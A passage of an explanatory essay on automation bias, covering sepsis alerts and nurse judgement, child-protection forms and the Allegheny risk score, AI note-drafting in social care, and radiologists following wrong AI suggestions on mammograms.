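| Alert | 23 | 169 | 192 |
| No alert | 47 | 761 | 808 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Before any alert, a patient has a 7 per cent chance of sepsis. An alert raises this to 12 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 6 per cent. A nurse therefore has almost no reason to worry less about a patient when no alert appears.

A nurse can't tell from the bedside how accurate a sepsis alert system is. When an alert appears, she checks the patient and usually finds no sepsis, but that would happen with a good system too, because sepsis is uncommon and an early warning should come before the obvious signs. If the patient gets antibiotics and stays well, she can't tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

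The missed patients are harder still to notice, because no alert draws her attention to the software when one of them falls ill. Even if she keeps count, about seven in 100 patients will have sepsis. A model that catches a third of those cases will flag two or three, and one that catches 60 per cent will flag about four. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Many patients will also have moved to another ward before anyone knows the outcome.

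Some alerts are correct but come too late to help. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. But to a nurse, an alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics only seems to confirm that the model works.

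Finding the fault therefore took a team with records from thousands of hospital stays. Sánchez makes a similar distinction. Clinicians can recognise advice that plainly conflicts with the condition of the patient in front of them, but routine use of the sepsis model did not show that it performed poorly across patients as a whole.

Results varied between hospitals, so a nurse who had learned to trust the alert at one might have had no reason to trust it at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and reported 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations that ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

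Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. When both versions were set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one.

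Most alerts are still false. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, which is likely to cause alert fatigue. The score threshold that catches 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so the same threshold can catch different shares of cases in different hospitals. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

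### When a nurse disagrees

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement rather than superseding it.

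Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. His hospital's policy still requires staff to assess each one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, said that a sensor worn on the chest produced vague alerts, often after nurses had already noticed the patient's decline. She felt that managers took nurses' questions about it as resistance to technology. The hospital tried the sensor alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

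These are individual accounts, and Beebe was also a union representative who had asked for talks about the device. A union survey could show how many members report similar experiences, but not how often nurses follow alerts they believe to be wrong. To measure that, a hospital would have to record each nurse's judgement before the alert appeared and compare it with what she did.

Nurses can follow bad advice for two different reasons. Morey's participants changed their ratings although nobody was pressing them to, which is automation bias. Hart never believed the alert, but a colleague with authority over him told him to act on it. If he had complied, the record would have looked the same as if he had believed it. Better training might help a nurse who believes a wrong prediction, but a nurse in Hart's position needs the authority to refuse, particularly since nurses may have to answer for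 the result.

### What the form leaves out

Nurses record much of their work in a flowsheet, a grid of timed observations in which they enter numbers, tick boxes or choose from lists. Many hospitals turn some of these entries into an *early-warning score*. The best known is the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which dates from 2012. It is the sum of points for abnormal vital signs, oxygen level, need for extra oxygen and mental state. The record system usually calculates the total after the nurse has charted, and a call to the emergency team is recommended if it is seven or more, as Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025) explain in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*.

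A score is useful because a newly qualified nurse can see that it has reached seven, and a tired doctor on the telephone can't easily dispute it. But Gazmuri and colleagues write that NEWS lacks consistent evidence of improving patient outcomes. They are not neutral, because their own hospital uses a rival system in which a single warning sign is enough to call the team.

Adding up points discards information. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses an older score in which a heart rate from 111 to 129 earns two points. A patient whose pulse climbs from 112 to 128 overnight still earns two points in the morning, although a nurse looking at the readings in order would see the rise. Wan and colleagues also gave missing observations zero points, as they say nurses often do when adding up the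 score by hand, so an unmeasured temperature counts the same as a normal one.

Other information never reaches the score because there is no field for it. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* attributes avoidable deaths in part to staff recognising other changes too late, such as those in a patient's appearance or behaviour. A patient may answer questions more slowly than he did the day before, or his skin may look wrong to a nurse who has washed him every morning.

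*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that nurses document concerns in flowsheet comments that other staff rarely view. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front, and everyone who picked it up would notice. The electronic record had no equally visible way to flag a concern.

A score can also make it harder for a nurse to speak up. Wan and colleagues describe nurses who struggle to justify a concern when the vital signs have not changed or a model has not reached its threshold. *When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of nurses' intuition, warns that reliance on scores and colour codes can lead hospitals to overlook what nurses know from experience, which is often the earliest sign of decline.

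This is evidence that nurses' judgement goes missing from the record, but it doesn't show that ticking boxes makes them think less. Bainbridge's remark that people can log numbers without noticing them is a reason to suspect that it does. Testing this would mean comparing how well nurses recognise the same patients' problems after charting them in different ways.

### Worry as a predictor

Some hospitals have tried to record worry as a separate item on the form. *Changes in vital signs* cites several studies in which one such tool, the Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score, improved the identification of patients at risk. In the United Kingdom, Martha's Rule was introduced after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis after hospital staff did not act on her family's concerns. The rule lets anyone alarmed about a patient, including a relative, call for an urgent review.

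A nurse's judgement does not improve every prediction, though. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study of 46,912 emergency visits in which triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted. The nurses were right 81.6 per cent of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4 per cent. Combining the two predictions did not help. Triage nurses see each patient only briefly, and the model was trained on 1.8 million earlier visits. A ward nurse who has looked after someone for three days can more easily notice a change that the software has no data on.

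### Reading concern from charting patterns

The CONCERN system, developed by a team that includes researchers at Columbia University, is designed to detect a nurse's worry without her having to report it. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to go back sooner than the routine requires, take the blood pressure again and perhaps add a comment. Each entry is timestamped, and the software uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk, which it displays to both nurses and doctors. A doctor on another floor can then see that the nurse is worried about the patient, even if the vital signs are still normal.

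Researchers tested the CONCERN early warning system for a year in 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 patient admissions. They randomly assigned units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. In units with CONCERN, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 per cent in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives the reduction in the risk of death as 35.6 per cent. The raw rates differ by about 42 per cent, so the smaller figure presumably adjusts for differences between the groups. Stays were 11.2 per cent shorter in units with CONCERN, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5 per cent lower.

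Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent. This may be how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients early enough to treat them. But some of those patients might have recovered where they were. Kelly Gleason, a nurse and researcher, asks in UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason* whether "that rescue" was "ever going to be needed". The lower death rate makes it unlikely that all the extra transfers were unnecessary, but it doesn't identify the ones that were.

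The trial is much stronger evidence than anything available for the Epic model, because it measured what happened to patients and not just how well the software ranked them. However, it tested everything the units received, including the display and the training, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the charting patterns.

Wan and colleagues tried to isolate their predictive value using the records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from American hospitals. They tested how well each method identified, 12 hours in advance, patients who would die or have a cardiac arrest.

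| Information used | Share of deteriorating patients found | Share of flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of charting | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The frequency of nurses' charting predicted patients' deterioration about as well as vital signs did, and combining the two predicted it best. The comparison somewhat favors the charting data, because the researchers trained the two models that used it on these patients' records but applied the vital-sign score with a fixed cut-off. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the training. All three methods missed most of the patients who deteriorated.

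In the same records, nurses had charted blood pressure an average of 35 times for patients who later deteriorated and 22 times for other patients. Both groups averaged 1.3 written notes. The notes may still have contained useful reasoning that counting them did not reveal.

Frequent charting is not always a sign of worry, since a doctor may have ordered extra checks or a high early-warning score may have required them. *When Nurses Worry* describes one Australian scheme in which a score of three may prompt the nurse to repeat the vital signs within an hour. CONCERN works best when nurses can decide for themselves to check a patient again. If a hospital used risk scores to determine which patients nurses checked and how often, the timestamps would reflect the hospital's rules and be a much weaker sign of what the nurses had noticed.

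## Social workers, assessment forms and risk scores in child protection

Child-protection social workers have to record things like how a father speaks to his son or why a grandmother is worried, which fit less easily into boxes than the measurements that fill most of a nurse's charting form. They then have to judge whether the child is safe at home. In England, social workers had to do this work through a national system of fixed forms with deadlines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who answer calls about possible abuse worked with a computed risk score. Many British social workers now use software that records conversations and drafts their notes.

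### England's Integrated Children's System

The Integrated Children's System (ICS) reached councils nationally from early 2007. A public inquiry into the death of a child, Victoria Climbié, had heavily criticised the London borough of Haringey for how it handled referrals (reports of concern about a child). The government wanted every council to follow the same steps and leave proof that it had. The ICS was a specification that listed the information to collect, the stages of a case and a set of model forms, and software companies built products to match.

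The council had one day from receiving a referral to decide how to respond and log the decision. If it chose an initial assessment, a social worker had seven working days to see the child and complete the assessment. The form was typically ten pages long, with more than twenty free-text boxes for matters such as the child's "self-care skills" and the "family's social integration". Every child in a family needed a separate record. The software locked the text after 24 hours, and workers then needed special permission to correct it.

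Wastell, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Chiasmus of Design*, studied how social workers used these systems. Their ethnography, which involved watching people at work over long periods, covered 15 teams in five councils: a London borough, a county, a northern metropolitan borough, a unitary authority and a rural area of Wales. From 2007, they carried out about 240 days of observation and analysis, 60 interviews and 10 focus groups.

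At four of the five sites, teams received far more referrals than they could manage, in some cases over 300 a month. One team leader, who had 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day, admitted that under this pressure her team was looking to close cases rather than open them. Workers used rules of thumb to close cases. They routinely classed anonymous referrals as malicious. They closed cases about children over 13 because they assumed these children had lived with the problem for a long time and must be quite resilient. They answered some notifications of domestic violence with an automatic letter and made no enquiries.

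Staff took more shortcuts with cases that got past this stage. One manager pointed out that the form's wording did not require the social worker to have seen the child, so the answer could be "yes" if a teacher had. Other workarounds were safer. For example, some teams logged an assessment as complete to meet the deadline but kept the case open while they gathered more information, which they could do only as long as senior managers didn't notice.

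The records were thin, and the researchers who read 65 of them at one site struggled to form a picture of any child because the story was split across so many boxes. Workers at all five sites coped by "front and back-ing", their term for filling in the referral at the front and the outcome at the back while skipping the middle pages, which were about the child. One worker said that for families with several children she would "massage" the information into the plural, so that a sentence about "the children" fitted every record. Siblings could easily end up with the same paragraph even if one was coping and another was frightened.

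This is good evidence of what workers did, because the researchers watched them do it in very different places. It is weaker evidence of causes, because the researchers made no comparison with teams that used paper, and a team with too few staff and 300 referrals a month would be tempted to cut corners under any system. Wastell and colleagues describe their own tone as polemical, and White sat on the government task force that was reviewing social work. The researchers also did not measure whether more children came to harm. Their closest evidence was a common pattern in the files of open cases, where a child had been through several initial assessments of growing severity before the council took the case on.

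The deadlines and the form fields probably caused different problems. A worker with a seven-day deadline has a reason to close the case before the health visitor rings back, however good the form is. The loss of the family's story owes more to the form splitting it into boxes, and extra time would not have fixed that. Wastell and colleagues blame the rigid workflow and overcomplicated forms more than the software, although they think paper would have left more room to improvise. *When policy o'erleaps itself* (White, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) likewise criticises both the performance targets and the centrally prescribed model of practice.

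There is also slight evidence of never-skilling, where workers never learn a skill in the first place. Working quickly became a habit, especially among newer staff, but nobody tested how well those workers would have assessed a family with more time and no form.

### What the forms were good for

Without a form, one social worker may ask about a child's health or schooling while another does not. A list of headings reminds a tired worker to ask questions she might otherwise forget, and makes it more likely that families with the same problem will face the same enquiries. A log of each step helps an inquiry establish who knew what and when, and can help adults who were in care as children find out why. Most practitioners in the ethnography welcomed electronic recording in principle.

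In one respect the shortcuts strengthen the case for forms. Teams, not officials, made up the rules that teenagers are resilient and that neighbours are malicious, and giving teams more discretion without more time would not obviously have stopped this. Better wording on the form would have prevented at least one trick, because a worker can't use a teacher's visit to fill in a box for the date when she herself spoke to the child alone.

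However, prompts help only when workers answer them, and these workers skipped most of the ones about the child. The audit trail was also unreliable. Where teams logged unfinished assessments as complete, an auditor would have seen that the deadline was met but not that the worker still had doubts.

### The Munro review

The ICS became a public issue after a 17-month-old boy, known at first as Baby P, died in Haringey in August 2007. When the trial ended in late 2008, newspapers reported that forms and deadlines had left less time for visiting families, and the union Unison said that staff were avoiding the system when they could get away with it.

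In June 2010 the government commissioned Eileen Munro to review child protection. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) called for "a child-centred system". According to a summary by the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), also titled *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, the central question was what helps professionals "make the best judgments they can to protect a ...". Munro concluded that child protection had become too bureaucratic and focused on compliance, and that it should value and develop expertise instead. She recommended less central prescription, more freedom for councils to design their own services, and a chief social worker to connect the government with the profession.

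The government appointed a chief social worker for children, and in 2013 it changed the statutory guidance to replace the separate initial and core assessments with a single assessment that could take up to 45 working days. Workers no longer had to close a case within a week without hearing from a school that was on holiday. But the guidance kept the one-day deadline for deciding what to do with a referral, which had led to the quickest dismissals in the ethnography. Longer assessments also did not reduce the number of referrals.

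### A risk score with a fault in it

The workers who answer Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call needs an investigation. They can consult hundreds of data items about the family, including earlier reports, criminal records and use of public services, but can hardly review them all systematically on every call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the data into a score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models estimate each child's chance of being placed outside the home and of being reported again. The worker sees the highest score for any child on either measure. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

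The county later discovered and disclosed that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake. For example, the model could have scored a mother with several earlier reports as if she had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to give a real hotline false scores on purpose.

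The researchers recalculated the score that the tool should have displayed for each call and compared it with the one the worker saw. Suppose two calls both displayed 13, but one should have displayed 18. A worker who relied only on the screen would be equally likely to investigate either call, while one who used other information well would be more likely to investigate the call that should have displayed 18. The analysis covered 11,802 referrals, excluding those that workers had no choice about investigating, such as reports of sexual abuse.

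| What the worker saw | Was the displayed score right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Right or too high | around 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All labelled calls | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label was wrong | 57% |

Workers were good at spotting families whose risk the tool had underestimated, and so avoided many omission errors. They also investigated about 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. They did less well when the score was too high. They rejected a wrong "mandatory" label somewhat more often than a right one, but still investigated 57 per cent of the families wrongly given it. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to their decisions. Workers may lean towards investigating on purpose, since a needless visit is bad for a family but a missed case of abuse can be fatal.

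The workers took some account of the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71 per cent of the calls whose correct score qualified them for the label, up from 58 per cent before, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

Workers investigated high-risk calls about as often when the tool displayed a low score and no label, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the label having caused that rise, because workers should then have investigated fewer of these calls. The tool's arrival may have led workers to look harder at families' records in general, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores for a difference to appear.

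"Correct" here means only the score that the model would have produced with the right data, which is itself a prediction about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked what happened after the investigations. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 had been too low, more than half of the investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of those into other calls in that range. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help. However, the comparison leaves out the calls they turned away, and the social workers who visited may have relied on the same records.

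### Why the call screeners were less misled

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still hear the caller's account and open the original data. The fault had corrupted the score but left the family's history intact elsewhere in the system.

Access to the right information can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Skitka's and Morey's experiments had it too. The call screeners had other advantages. They had learned to make these decisions without a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. They also had to consider the caller's story whatever the score was. And the county did not expect them to follow the score every time, since long-term risk is only one reason to investigate a family today.

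Skitka's aid also gave instructions that were plainly wrong, whereas a score of 14 that should have been 16 is only slightly misleading. A worker who disregards a two-point difference hasn't shown much resistance to automation bias. The 57 per cent for wrongly labelled calls can't be compared directly with the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because many of the families in those calls would have warranted an investigation anyway.

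The result is most likely to carry over to systems that fail in the same way, with a faulty input that the professional can look up elsewhere. It is less reassuring about dangers the model was not built to detect. If a violent man has just moved in and no agency has a record of him, even a score calculated from correct inputs will be too low, and by the study's method, a worker who agreed with that score would count as right. The study also does not show that workers can find a fault in the software. They seem to have compensated for this fault on individual calls without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but add that a tidy summary might also have discouraged them from opening the records.

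The study ended in December 2017, only 17 months after the hotline began using the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined later, and so had always had a score, would do as well. If the existing workers did well because they had experience working without the tool, that advantage would fade as they left, much as Bainbridge expected in automated plants.

Judges have responded less evenly to wrong scores and recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Studies of bail decisions elsewhere found that judges overrode risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. The Allegheny data gave no sign that workers' adherence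 to scores differed by race in a way that would have widened existing disparities.

### Software that drafts the record

Paperwork is still a large part of social work, and councils have turned to AI tools that record and transcribe meetings and draft notes or assessments. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. In a late 2025 survey of English councils, reported in Mondaq's *Children’s Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*, 79 per cent used some form of AI in children's services, but only 4 per cent had an AI strategy specific to those services.

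A worker can accept a draft note as written or check it against what she remembers. This is similar to the choice she faces with a decision aid, although the note contains no advice on what to do about the child. Leaving in an invented statement is much like a commission error, and failing to notice that the summary has dropped something important is much like an omission error.

Councils have mostly measured time savings. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in adult social care in Swindon cut administrative time by 63 per cent. Writing up an assessment took an hour and a half instead of four hours. The conversation with the person also became shorter, falling from an hour and a half to 30 minutes, and the department presents this as a gain too. Some of it may be, if workers no longer stop to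 take notes. But staff in Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, estimated that manual note-taking took up 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings. At that rate, removing it would shorten a 90-minute conversation only to about an hour. The other half hour that was cut may be time in which people used to talk about their lives. The department's announcement gives no error rates.

Dumfries and Galloway ran its own pilot in adult protection. Its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, told a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that the savings were up to nine hours a week on average. He said that staff felt more present in conversations and that the council would not use the time to give them more cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, heard of another manager who wanted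 to test whether the tools would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Extra visits would leave less of the saved time for checking the drafts.

The institute's study, based on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities, mostly with social workers, is the best source on errors. Many interviewees were enthusiastic, and one couldn't imagine doing the job without the tool, but they had also found serious mistakes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one draft indicated a client had suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned any, though the worker caught the error. Other notes contained wrong names, and someone's talk about a cat went onto a child's file. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, told the CELCIS webinar of records that dwelt on the weather or a pet when the conversation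 had been about a child's distress at her parents' arguments. The ICS forms had split a family's story across separate boxes, and a fluent summary could also obscure it.

Some workers checked the drafts line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. None thought errors had slipped through in their own records, but several had seen what they took to be AI errors in colleagues' work. Some workers were therefore probably missing errors in their own records, and those who checked least were the least likely to notice. Bruff said it was difficult to tell how often errors occur because councils' evaluations tend to concentrate on efficiency and many councils can't afford to study anything else.

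The public seems to care a good deal about this check. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) examines attitudes to the tools in social care. At the webinar, Meers described an experiment in which English carers read about an assessment with manual notes, an AI summary that a social worker checked, or an AI summary with no mention of checking. Support for the AI summary was much lower when no check was mentioned. When a social worker had checked it, the carers rated it higher than manual notes on transparency, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person. A promise that "a social worker checks every note" may win people's consent even if the check takes only two minutes.

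Social workers would miss some faults even if they checked carefully. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes a study in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems, compared with men's, when it summarised case notes. A social worker who reads one woman's summary may find nothing false in it, and has no summary for a matching man to compare it with.

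The legal charity JUSTICE has warned that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*), so it may be impossible to check the draft later. If a parent then tells a family court "I didn't say that", the judge has only the draft and two people's memories. A recording could give families a better audit trail than the ICS did, but only if somebody keeps it. The government's first national guidance on AI in social care, published in November 2026, is non-statutory (News Anyway, 2026, *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care*).

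Drafting tools can also misrepresent evidence. According to *AI is being used in social services* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2025), a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft documents, and it described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The draft mentioned the doll but presented a sign of abuse as a reassuring detail. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

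Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes a 2026 English care case in which an independent social worker had Microsoft Copilot generate an entire report from her notes. Two of her reports still contained Copilot's comments, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She maintained that the conclusions were hers. The judge had no significant objection to using AI for transcription or grammar, but found that Copilot had supplied the analysis and structure, and that the report sounded very different from the woman giving evidence. The judge could place little weight on the report, partly because the social worker's own evidence also lacked rigour and clarity of thought.

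One case can't establish that the two problems are connected, although many people work out what they think by writing it down. The social worker might have reasoned just as loosely over a report she had typed herself. To test the connection, researchers would need to compare how well social workers analyse the same families when they write the assessment and when they edit a draft, then test regular users of the software again without it.

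## Radiologists and pathologists reading images with a suggested answer

A radiologist can check a suggested answer by looking at the image again, whereas a social worker has to check a drafted note against her memory of a conversation. Researchers can also check the radiologist's answer, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually reveals whether the patient had cancer. They can therefore count the errors that professionals make when the advice is right, when it is wrong and sometimes when there is none.

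American hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit, as the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The way people responded to the marks may have been part of the problem. *The message matters* cites experiments in which correct marks reduced missed cancers, but people missed cancers much more often when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software. False marks also led to more false alarms.

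### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The category helps doctors decide whether a woman needs further tests. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The system was a simulation, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Its screen looked realistic and included a heat map of the breast (AuntMinnie, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, 2023).

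The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so a department that looked only at those cases would not notice how much its junior readers depended on the system. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

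The ten correct suggestions came first to make the system credible. In a clinic, a radiologist would normally see many correct suggestions before a wrong one, and would trust the software by then. Without those ten, the experiment would mostly have measured how radiologists treat an unfamiliar product.

The system then gave wrong answers in 30 per cent of cases, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy works out at about 62 per cent. If the system were wrong in 3 per cent of cases and the readers behaved the same way, it would be about 78 per cent. But radiologists who met fewer errors might be less watchful, a limitation this experiment shares with others that plant many errors. On the other hand, nobody's treatment depended on the experiment, so the readers may have looked less carefully than they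 do at work. The figures show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but a hospital can't use them to predict its own error rate.

Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so we can't tell from their figures whether the right suggestions helped. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because a reader who rates a harmless finding one category too high may only bring the woman back sooner than necessary.

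A later experiment led by Pesapane used the output of a real system. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the system's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating to match the wrong advice 33.9 per cent of the time. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. The two rates measure slightly different things, but they offer little evidence that this protects readers much.

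Heat maps showing which parts of the image the system had relied on cut both rates by about half. This is a better result than Morey and colleagues got with annotations in their nursing experiment, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The radiologists used the heat maps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also altered only the system's recommendation, so the heat map probably still reflected its original reading. A mismatch between the two would have been a clue that a real error might not provide.

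### When the system marks nothing

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, worked with a commercial AI system. The readers judged 60 cases without it and, six weeks later, the same cases with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers chose cases that the system often got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

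The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the system, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The same people read the same images both times, so the fall can't be due to the difficulty of the cases.

The system's false marks did not reduce accuracy. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy women whose mammograms the system had marked, compared with only 21 per cent unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the system, even though it displayed three marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A score of 10 may well reassure a reader who is worried about a shadow.

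Both results would follow if the readers had simply become less willing to call anyone back, since they would then miss more cancers and alarm fewer healthy women. A Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same combination. With AI support, sensitivity was 7 per cent lower, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 28 per cent higher, and the readers took 38 per cent less time.

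The eye-tracking data suggest that the readers searched a little less. On the cancers the system missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. On the false marks, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort.

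That is probably only part of the explanation. Over a 25-second reading, the drop in the fixation rate comes to less than one fixation, yet the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found unaided. Some of them may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the system had not marked it, much as the students in the prescribing experiment opened the right drug entry and missed the warning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether each reader's gaze landed on the missed cancer, which can't be determined from an average fixation rate.

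The readers' gaze did not change when the system was right. But the system correctly marked nothing in only six cases, which is too few to tell whether readers search less whenever it marks nothing.

Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had a better result. In it, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without a different commercial system. Hall (2025) reports that with the system they spent more time looking at the lesions and ranked the cases by risk slightly better, while their sensitivity, specificity and reading time stayed much the same. The two studies are compatible, because if a mark draws the reader's eye to one part of the breast, it helps when the cancer is there but may hurt when the cancer is elsewhere.

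Experience seems to protect readers more against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the system put a false mark on a scan, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent. For very experienced readers, the figure stayed at 63 per cent. An expert can quickly dismiss a false mark because it shows her exactly where to look, but to catch an unmarked cancer she has to search the whole image as if the system were not there. This would explain why Taib's experienced readers coped with the false marks but missed so many unmarked cancers.

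### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

Radiologists also get wrong advice from other radiologists. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but some participants read that the advice came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the adviser had performed as well as experts in the field.

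Whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Wrong advice misled both groups of doctors regardless of its stated source. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. A hospital that asks its radiologists whether they trust the software may therefore learn little about whether they follow its advice.

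Part of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a plausible adviser. But the setting still matters. A radiologist usually looks at an image before asking a colleague about it and can then dispute the colleague's answer, whereas software can put a diagnosis on every image before anyone has looked.

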